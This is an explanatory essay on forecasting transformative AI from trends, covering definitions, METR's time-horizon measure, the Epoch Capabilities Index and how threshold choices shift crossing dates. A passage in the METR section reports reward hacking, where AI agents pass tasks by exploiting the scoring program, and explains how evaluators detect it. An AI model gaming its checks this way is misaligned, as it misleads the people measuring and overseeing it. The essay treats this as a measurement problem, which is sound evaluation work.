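# Forecasting Transformative AI from Trend Data

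## What a trend toward transformative AI would be

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, a change that people often compare in scale with the industrial revolution. Researchers disagree about when it will come, and some doubt that it will come at all. Some forecasters try to date it from trend data. They choose an indicator, which is a quantity that people have measured repeatedly, such as the length of task an AI system can complete. They then fit a curve to the measurements and extend it to a threshold, the level they judge marks the change. The crossing date is the day the indicator first reaches the threshold.

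### Definitions of transformative AI

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), gave the loosest definition in use. His *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He cited the industrial revolution, the agricultural revolution and the emergence of humans as precedents. The definition conveys the scale of the change, but nobody could score a forecast with it, because two people looking at the same world in 2040 could disagree about whether it had become qualitatively different, and no measurement would settle the matter.

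An older definition, from Karnofsky (2016) in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is AI that sets off a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is more open to dispute than it sounds. The world economy grew less than threefold between 1760 and 1840 and well over tenfold between 1940 and 2020, so someone could argue that ordinary computers already meet it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, says most readers also take the comparison too lightly, perhaps because they have heard so much talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution dwarfs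 the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to clear up the ambiguity by splitting the term into three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo. AI is narrowly transformative if it causes such change in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. It is transformative if the change reaches most important aspects of life, as it did with electricity, and radically transformative if measures of human progress also depart from their earlier trend, as they did in the industrial revolution. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the radical level. A forecaster who has electricity in mind ought to give an earlier date than one who has the industrial revolution in mind, and the two could disagree about dates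 without noticing that they are forecasting different events.

Several writers have put numbers on the definition so that a forecast could be right or wrong. Karnofsky's longer definition of 2016 would count, among other things, AI able to do the tasks that then made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, at about the cost of a human worker. A survey of experts, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), defined it as AI replacing humans for 50% or more of economically useful work, but acknowledged substantial ambiguity. Ajeya Cotra, then Karnofsky's colleague, used economic growth instead. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives her definition as AI that drives gross world product to grow at about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. Economists have set a lower threshold. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025),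 in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, use the term, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports, for AI that raises the growth of total-factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) at least three- to fivefold. Where that productivity grows 1% a year, their threshold would be 3 to 5%, which would be a boom by ordinary standards but is far below Cotra's 20%.

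Economic growth can be a late or incomplete measure of transformative AI. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra spoke of systems "capable of causing" the tenfold acceleration. A system could have that capability for years while laws, habits or a shortage of machines held growth back. Official statistics may also miss part of the effect. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarize work by Coyle and Poquiz on how gross domestic product leaves out free digital goods and quality improvements in personalized services.

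In 2021, Karnofsky preferred to define the cause and leave the size of the effect open. He coined the term PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for an AI system or collection of systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA is narrower than artificial general intelligence, which can do any intellectual task a person can, because it only needs to do work connected with research. He expected it to be transformative because it would create a feedback loop in which new ideas make it possible to build more and better AI systems, which then have more ideas. Today, innovation depends on human minds, whose number grows slowly. PASTA is easier to recognize than a qualitatively different future, but its definition doesn't specify how much faster science has to go.

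### Karnofsky's argument about trends

A forecaster can estimate when the world population will reach 10 billion by measuring its current size and growth rate and extrapolating. Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* contrasts this with forecasting transformative AI, where there is no measure of "transformativeness" that rises a little every year. *The Transform-o-meter* (2022) later proposed a method for rating the impact of any innovation, so that the wheel could be compared with calculus or the American Constitution, but rating individual innovations does not by itself produce a yearly series to extrapolate.

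The obvious substitute is how impressive or capable AI systems are. Karnofsky saw no reason to count on this improving in a way that makes forecasting easy. Anyone could forecast when AI would match a full scientist if it passed a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one a few years later, then earned a PhD, then did Nobel-worthy work, all at a regular pace over decades. But computers played superhuman chess in 1997, long before they could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. AI might instead match insects, then mice, then monkeys, and reach a fourth-grader's level only at the very end. Or it might master whatever a person can do in one second, then whatever takes ten seconds, which he thought would also be confusing to forecast from. AI researchers he knew could disagree about whether the same result was huge or minor. As far as he could tell, experts would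 fiercely dispute any definition of capability used to plot the trend.

Part of that complaint is out of date, because forecasters now have numerical scales that did not exist in 2021. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability. It puts the one-second, ten-second idea into practice. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for each AI model estimated from many benchmarks. Forecasters therefore have a vertical axis, but experts can still dispute how far up it transformative AI lies.

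Karnofsky argued that an unfamiliar future can still sometimes be foreseen from an underlying quantity. Water at 150°F shows no more bubbles than water at 70°F, yet a person with a thermometer can predict that it will bubble at 212°F. In January 2020 there were few cases of COVID-19 and no sense of a global emergency, but case counts were growing exponentially, and some people extrapolated from them to overflowing hospitals and closed schools. Climatologists forecast greenhouse gas emissions first and use those forecasts to project temperatures, which gives more extreme results for 2100 than extrapolating past temperatures would. Astronomers can predict when the sun will die even though no trend of it growing colder or darker is visible today. For AI, Karnofsky hoped to find underlying factors that change regularly enough to predict, such as the size and cost of models, and then to argue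 that transformative AI becomes likely once those factors reach some level.

Karnofsky took something like PASTA to be in a sense inevitable if society and computing keep advancing. He reasoned that human brains are numerous and seem to need no rare materials, so people should eventually manage to reproduce what matters in them. His method therefore estimates when such AI will arrive, assuming that it eventually will. A reader who rejects that assumption can accept every measured trend and still deny that the trends lead to such AI.

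### Where the boiling-water analogy holds

The analogy does show why "nothing looks different yet" is a bad reason to conclude that nothing is coming, since water can look still while the stove is heating it.

To predict a date, though, the water analogy relies on a known threshold, which AI forecasters do not have. People have seen water boil and know that it happens at 212°F. If the water is at 150° and warms by 10° a minute, it will boil in 6.2 minutes. If nobody had ever seen water boil, and the best guess for its boiling point were between 180° and 400°, the same measurements would give a range of 3 to 25 minutes. In the other analogies, the link between the quantity and the event is also known, since hospitals know how many beds they have and physicists know how stars burn. No one has watched a society go through the transition to transformative AI, so forecasters have to rely on argument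 to set the threshold.

Karnofsky himself gave a reason to think the argument will be hard. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he granted that AI able to automate 99% of research might have far less effect than AI able to automate all of it, because the remaining 1% could hold up everything else. If a project takes a person 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly, the project takes 10 days. That is a tenfold speed-up, and making the AI better at the work it already does won't increase it. If AI does 99 days' worth, the speed-up is a hundredfold, so automating those nine extra days adds another factor of ten, as much as automating the first 90 did. An indicator such as "share of research automated" could therefore climb steadily for years, with most of the consequences coming only as it neared 100%.

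Some of what remains may not be solvable by intelligence at all. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe work by the economist Ben Jones in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the speed of innovation even when AI intelligence is unlimited. Karnofsky replies that full automation need not cover the whole economy. AI that could develop ever better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough, since each of these helps to make more of the others. He admits that he has not shown in detail how this would happen. On his account, the threshold is a high degree of automation in a limited set of activities, which narrows the search but doesn't provide a specific figure like 212°.

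### Terms and small numbers

Take an invented indicator that read 10 at the start of 2022, 20 a year later, then 40, then 80 at the start of 2025. It doubles every year. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential growth, and if the doubling time is *D* and the starting value *Q*₀, the value after a time *t* is

*Q*(*t*) = *Q*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*).

On an ordinary chart this curve gets steeper over time. A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height, so 10 to 20 takes up as much room as 40 to 80, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in *D* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at Cotra's 20 to 30% doubles in roughly four years or less.

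Extrapolation means extending the fitted curve beyond the last observation. The time from the last reading to the crossing date is *D* × log₂(*T*/*Q*₀), where *Q*₀ is now 80. If the threshold *T* is 1,000, log₂(12.5) is about 3.6, so the indicator crosses in the summer of 2028. A forecast from the same four data points that extended only the last year's gain of 40 points as a straight line would put the crossing in 2048, 23 years after the last reading.

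A curve that fits past data can also fail completely as a forecast. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and extrapolated it to an infinite population on Friday, November 13, 2026. Open Philanthropy notes in a study of long-run growth that they were evidently joking. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

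A forecaster should also state how uncertain the forecast is, and two kinds of interval are easy to confuse. Suppose 25 AI models released in the same month average 100 points on a test, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10. A 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from about 96 to 104. A 95% prediction interval, the range in which the next single model is likely to score, runs from about 79 to 121. With 2,500 models, the confidence interval would shrink to less than a point wide, but the prediction interval would stay near 80 to 120 because individual models would still differ. Similarly, a forecaster can know the slope of a fitted trend quite precisely and still not know what next year's best model will score. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the fitted curve has the wrong shape.

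The median is the middle value. If five forecasters name 2028, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2100, the median is 2032, but the average is 2046 because one answer is so much later than the rest. If the last forecaster says "never" instead of 2100, the median is still 2032 but the average is undefined. This is why these forecasts usually report medians. In 2021, Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, so his median was about 2060.

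A scenario is one internally consistent path the future could take, such as one in which spending on AI chips stops growing in 2028 and the doubling time lengthens. The forecaster may or may not give it a probability. An ensemble is a set of scenarios or model runs considered together. For example, three runs of the invented indicator, with doubling times of 9, 12 and 18 months, cross the threshold in 2027, 2028 and 2030. That spread is useful, but the share of runs that cross by a given year is a probability only if the forecaster has grounds for how the runs are weighted.

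### The five choices in every trend forecast

Forecasting transformative AI from a trend starts with choosing an indicator. The indicator can measure AI itself, such as its time horizon, an input to AI, such as the computing power used in training, or AI's effect on the economy. The biological-anchors method, which Karnofsky found the most informative in 2021, compares the computing power used in training with estimates drawn from living brains. An indicator closer to the economic effect is easier to connect with the definition of transformative AI but may not move until late.

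The forecast date depends heavily on which of the definitions above sets the threshold. Two economists could agree on every data point and still forecast transformative AI in different decades, if one requires productivity growth to triple and the other requires the world economy to grow ten times faster.

The forecaster then has to choose which curve to extend and how much of the past to fit it to. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives an example from economic history. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, and extending that record gives more of the same. But growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and extending the longer record gives growth above 30% a year, starting between 2043 and 2065.

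The fourth choice is what to hold fixed. The kettle forecast assumes that the stove stays on. A forecast from AI data usually assumes, often implicitly, that money, chips, electricity and researchers will keep arriving as they have, and that no government or company will halt development. Economists call this assuming "other things equal."

Last, the forecaster has to account for the uncertainty in all of this. A single date from a single curve hides that uncertainty, and an interval computed from the scatter of the data covers only the part due to noise. In the kettle example there was no noise, and the whole range of 3 to 25 minutes came from not knowing the boiling point.

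## What the capability indicators measure

Forecasts based on AI's own performance mostly use one of two indicators, METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both combine each AI system's results on various tests into one number using item-response theory, the statistical method examiners use to compare students who took different exams. METR then converts that number into minutes and hours of human work, while Epoch AI, the research institute behind the ECI, leaves it as a score.

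### How METR times a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced its time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, at which it succeeds half the time. The set METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a working function or train a classifier, and a program scores the result.

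The human times come from contractors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as possible. According to a review of the paper on the Emptysquare blog, METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours.

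About four people attempt a typical task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times to limit the effect of one slow worker. If three engineers take 20, 60 and 180 minutes, the ordinary average is 87 minutes but the geometric mean is 60. A fourth engineer who gave up would not be counted. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

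These rules can make the times too short or too long. Ignoring failed attempts makes a hard task look quicker than it would be for a typical engineer. But the contractors have never seen the project, so METR thinks its times are probably too long. A two-hour task in METR's sense takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, while someone who already knows the code might need much less.

### Reading a horizon off the curve

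METR runs each AI six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the probability that the AI completes a task that takes a human *t* minutes, the curve is

log(*p*/(1−*p*)) = *a* − *b*·log₂(*t*).

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A higher *a* means a more capable AI, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1 and the left side is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((*a*−1.386)/*b*) minutes.

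Two published horizons are enough to calculate a model's curve. For Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in late 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The base-2 logarithms of 289 and 27 minutes differ by 3.42, so *b* is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.405, and *a* is about 3.31. With that slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. On this curve, Opus 4.5 has a 96% chance of success on a one-minute task, 71% on a one-hour task and 33% on a 16-hour task.

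The same curve puts the 99% horizon at under seven seconds. That number is unreliable because it depends entirely on the shape of the curve's far end, and METR declines to report 99% horizons for this sort of reason. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could swing the result. But the gap does show how much the choice of success rate matters. For the same AI, a forecaster who requires 80% reliability starts from a horizon less than a tenth as long as one who accepts 50%.

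METR's 50% figures have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023). OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

These figures measure task difficulty, though people often mistake them for the length of time an AI can work unattended. An AI is usually several times faster than the human on tasks it completes.

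A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and it can include some that a model completes every time and others that it always fails. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task, a second attempt would raise the success rate from 50% to 75%. With GPT-5's actual pattern, the rate would rise only to about 58%, assuming even odds on the mixed third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same clustering across METR's data. An AI's repeated runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

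### How Epoch builds the ECI

Most of the benchmarks in the ECI, which are standard collections of test questions or tasks, have no human times attached, and no AI has taken all of them. Item-response theory gets round this by estimating the ability of each AI and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In its simplest form, an AI of ability *C* gets a proportion *p* of a benchmark of difficulty *D* right, where

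log(*p*/(1−*p*)) = *C* − *D*.

An invented example has three AI systems and two benchmarks, X and Y. The first system scores 73% on X, a log-odds of 1. The second scores 88% on X and 27% on Y, log-odds of 2 and −1. The third takes only Y and scores 50%, a log-odds of 0. If we set the difficulty of X to zero, the first system has ability 1 and the second has ability 2. The second system's log-odds on Y are −1, so Y must have difficulty 3, and the third system must have ability 3. The model therefore predicts that the third system would score 95% on X. Real data have far more scores than unknowns, and the scores never agree perfectly, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that fit best overall.

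The zero in this example was arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would multiplying them all by 10, as long as the formula then divided the difference by 10. Somebody has to choose where the scale starts and how big a point is, as Celsius did for temperature. An AI with an ECI of 150 is therefore not 50% more capable than one with 100, and no point on the scale corresponds to doing a particular job. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a tradeoff. Giving up an outside unit lets Epoch combine many benchmarks into one index but makes the index harder to interpret.

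Forecasters sometimes convert ECI scores into METR's time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A 15-point gain would then mean a horizon eight times as long. The conversion is useful when a model has an ECI score but no time horizon, but any fault in METR's scale carries over to the result. It also doesn't correct for a mismatch between benchmarks and ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

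### Equal multiples are not equal steps

On METR's logarithmic chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much room as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two would represent equal progress if each doubling of the time a task takes humans made it harder for AI by a constant amount, which the logistic formula assumes.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(*t*) in the formula with *f*(log₂(*t*)) and fitted *f* to the data, allowing any smooth curve that never falls. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two minutes.

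To illustrate how this affects a horizon with invented numbers, suppose difficulty rises by one unit each time human time doubles, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.4 units in total. An AI with a 2-minute horizon that improves by 0.4 units jumps to 30 minutes, a factor of 15. An AI with a 2-hour horizon that improves by the same amount reaches only 2 hours 38 minutes. On METR's chart, the first improvement would look far larger than the second, though the two are equal. The actual rise from GPT-4's 4-minute horizon to o1's 40-minute horizon crossed most of this flat stretch, so it probably took a smaller gain in ability than the tenfold increase suggests.

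Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by repeatedly fitting it to about four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Two versions of their model beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The different fits nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the trend's earlier values much more than its latest ones.

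Nguyen and Fithian's results also partly vindicate METR. Their model gives each AI an ability score that, much like the ECI, is not expressed in human time. When they rescaled those scores to fit METR's chart, the two matched almost perfectly. METR's curve may therefore track ability on software tasks well, with human-time labels that are somewhat off in the middle. They do not dispute the exponential growth.

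The result matters more for extrapolation. The tasks analysed stop at about 30 hours of human time, and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line with task length beyond that. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult than week-long ones, horizons will rise sharply with little change in underlying ability. Horizons could also stall where difficulty rises steeply. A forecaster who extends the trend to a threshold of months is guessing how difficulty grows with task length as well as how fast AI will progress.

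### Too few long tasks

To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the AI can do and tasks that it can't, and it has been running out of the second kind. Most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

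Claude Opus 4.6 came out days later and solved some of the hardest tasks in the new set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, but as Lee notes, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range, or 3.7 doublings. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." If the horizon doubles every four months, the true value could be anywhere from about five months of progress below the estimate to about ten months above it.

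A rough calculation shows why 31 long tasks leave the horizon so uncertain. If an AI solves 60% of them and the tasks are independent, the 95% interval for its true success rate on such tasks runs from 43% to 77%. With the slope of 0.405 worked out for Opus 4.5, that range corresponds to a thirteenfold difference in the horizon. METR computes its intervals differently, so the close match with Opus 4.6 is partly luck. Still, much of the uncertainty comes from the shallow slope, because small changes in the success rate produce large changes in the horizon.

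On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon is more reliable for now. Naam puts it at about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, and METR still has plenty of tasks of that length.

Longer tasks are expensive to make. Having four professionals attempt a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of paid work, so 30 such tasks would take 4,800 hours, more than two years' work for one person, before anyone checks that the tasks work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member expected colleagues to struggle to build software tasks that could measure true horizons through the end of 2026. The post mentions agents that had already written a browser or a C compiler, well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Their work was imperfect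 but better than a naive reading of their measured horizons would suggest.

Cheating is another source of error. An AI agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Suppose an AI passes 60% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, but a quarter of the passes involved cheating. Counting the cheating attempts as passes gives a horizon of about 32 hours, again using a slope of 0.405. Excluding them gives about 20 hours, and counting them as failures gives about 11. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended on this choice, and METR did not regard the figures as robust.

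### Realism and the human baselines

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the measurements of how long humans take to do them are poor.

METR lists several ways its tasks differ from real work. A program has to be able to score every task, which limits open-ended problems and the need for value judgments. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require using a scarce resource economically, and very few punish mistakes. METR adds that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic instead of algorithmic. Companies' own records also suggest that agents do worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's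 agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

METR also warns against applying its time horizons to other kinds of work. It found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some occupation is a thousand times shorter than in software and grows at the same rate, it lags by ten doublings, or more than three years at four months each. In some fields the measure may not work at all, because a time horizon means little where long tasks are no harder for AI than short ones. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time a video-understanding task takes humans was only weakly related to AI success, and a later study that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant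 work.

Witkin's other complaint is that METR bases its results on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". How much this matters depends on the kind of error it causes. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR times. If every human time were ten times too long, Opus 4.6's horizon would fall from 12 hours to 72 minutes, and all other horizons would shrink by the same factor. The doubling time would stay the same, but horizons would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, or about 13 months at four months per doubling.

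An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time more. Familiarity with a project probably saves little time on a four-minute task and a great deal on a twelve-hour one. If GPT-4's 4 minutes is correct but Opus 4.6's 12 hours should be 72 minutes, the doubling time between the two models, released 35 months apart, would be over eight months instead of under five.

Witkin's verdict is still too sweeping for software. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time strongly predicts which of METR's tasks an AI will solve, which would be surprising if the timings were worthless. But they assumed that the tasks represent real work, so their analysis doesn't answer his objection about realism. Software tasks with a checkable answer are a real category of work, and METR's horizon tracks AI performance on them reasonably well. The dispute is about how much AI performance on other kinds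 of work improves along with it.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR responded to some of these problems on November 20, 2026, with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

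The figures in circulation come from the press. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures fit the older record fairly well. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3 hours in August 2025, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 13 months later. If GPT-6 Astra can finish 40-hour tasks, the horizon doubled every 3.5 months in between. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours gives a doubling time of 4.0 months.

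That agreement makes the press figures plausible but only weakly confirms them, because METR changed its tasks in the meantime and the Opus 4.6 figure could be several times too high or too low. A work week is also longer than any task in the previous suite, so the new horizon relies on the added tasks and on estimates of how long people would take to do them.

METR also tried tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another, the systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that the systems fell short on open-ended tasks.

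These results cover only a few tasks, and the first depends on the opinions of METR's own staff. But reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect the gap. Companies have made much of their recent progress in coding and mathematics with this method, in which an AI practises on problems and is rewarded for its successes. It works best where a program can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and experts may disagree even then. To do all the human work in research, as Karnofsky's PASTA requires, an AI system would need this skill, but METR's time horizon could keep doubling for a while without it.

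## Where to put the threshold

A forecaster who extends METR's time horizon has to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete before it counts as transformative. In its 2025 paper, METR extrapolated to one month, or 167 working hours, and concluded that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if its results carried over to real software work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that readers took this for a forecast of general AI because few jobs require anyone to plan more than a month ahead. An AI that could do anything a person can do remotely in a month could therefore automate much of the economy.

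METR's tasks don't come close to covering "anything", though. METR rated their messiness on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts notes that they averaged 3.2 and that none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Messy work may also depend on something other than how long an agent can keep working. In Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, and they stopped with hours left and more than half of one budget unspent. Poor judgement limited them more than lack of time, which fits the poor results on METR's own judgement tasks.

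The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, requires a much longer horizon for what it calls an automated coder, an AI system that could replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, set his requirement at three years and cut it to one year in 2026. These are times on METR's scale, and Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, acknowledges that the *AI 2027* team knew benchmark times might differ greatly from real ones. Hardly anyone gives a programmer a single three-year task, but requiring a year of tidy work is one way to make sure that an AI can handle a shorter stretch of messy work.

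### The cost of a higher threshold

If an indicator doubles every *D* months, multiplying the threshold by *k* delays the crossing date by

*D* × log₂(*k*) months.

Raising the threshold tenfold adds 3.3 doublings, or about 12 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months. The delay doesn't depend on the indicator's current value, so at that pace, two forecasts whose thresholds differ tenfold will always be about a year apart.

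The table starts from press reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish a 40-hour task. It compares the recent doubling time of 3.6 months with the roughly seven months METR reported in 2025.

| Threshold | Working hours | Doublings needed | Crossing at 3.6 months each | Crossing at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| One year | 2,000 | 5.6 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
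| Three years | 6,000 | 7.2 | November 2028 | November 2030 |

Kokotajlo lowered the threshold from three years to one, so the trend crosses it about six months earlier at the faster pace, with no change in the data.

The required success rate is also part of the threshold. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar and points out that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so requiring 80% instead of 50% would delay the forecast by 3.4 doublings, or a year. For Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizons are about 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%, the delay is two doublings, or seven months. Extrapolating both models' results to 95% gives a delay of 15 to 26 months.

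Neither the case for a month nor the case for a year is strong enough to justify relying on one number, so it is better to treat the threshold as a probability distribution. Suppose the median is one year, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between one month and 12 years. Each limit is a factor of 12 from the median, or 3.6 doublings. Uncertainty about the threshold matters less when the indicator is growing fast. At 3.6 months per doubling, the crossing date has a median of May 2028 and an 80% interval from April 2027 to June 2029. At seven months per doubling, the interval runs from November 2027 to January 2032.

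The distribution should also include the possibility that no task length is enough because AI systems lack a skill that longer tasks don't measure. Giving this a 20% chance moves the median in the faster case only from May to August 2028. But the probability of a crossing then never rises above 80%, so there is no date by which a crossing is 90% likely.

### Shares of research and rates of growth

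A threshold defined as the share of research that AI has automated is closer to Karnofsky's PASTA. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy institute RAND, suggests that governments should revise any plans that assume a slow arrival if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. The study offers this threshold as a trigger for rethinking plans, so it can be less precise than one used to date the arrival itself.

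The difficulty is deciding what to count. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives figures from Google DeepMind's report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. AI writes more than 75% of the company's working code, but agents fully handled only 11.9% of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) in September 2026, up from 7.5% in April. Google DeepMind is well past 50% by the first measure and far below it by the second. Counting ideas would give a lower share still. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central to it. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they described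 developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A share can't exceed 100%, so its growth can't stay exponential and the doubling formula doesn't apply. A forecaster can extrapolate the log-odds instead. Google DeepMind's fully delegated share rose by 0.51 in log-odds over five months. At that rate it would reach 50% around May 2028 and 99% in early 2032. Two readings are far too few to make those dates reliable, but the gap of more than three years between them matters if, as Karnofsky granted, the last few percent of research can delay everything else.

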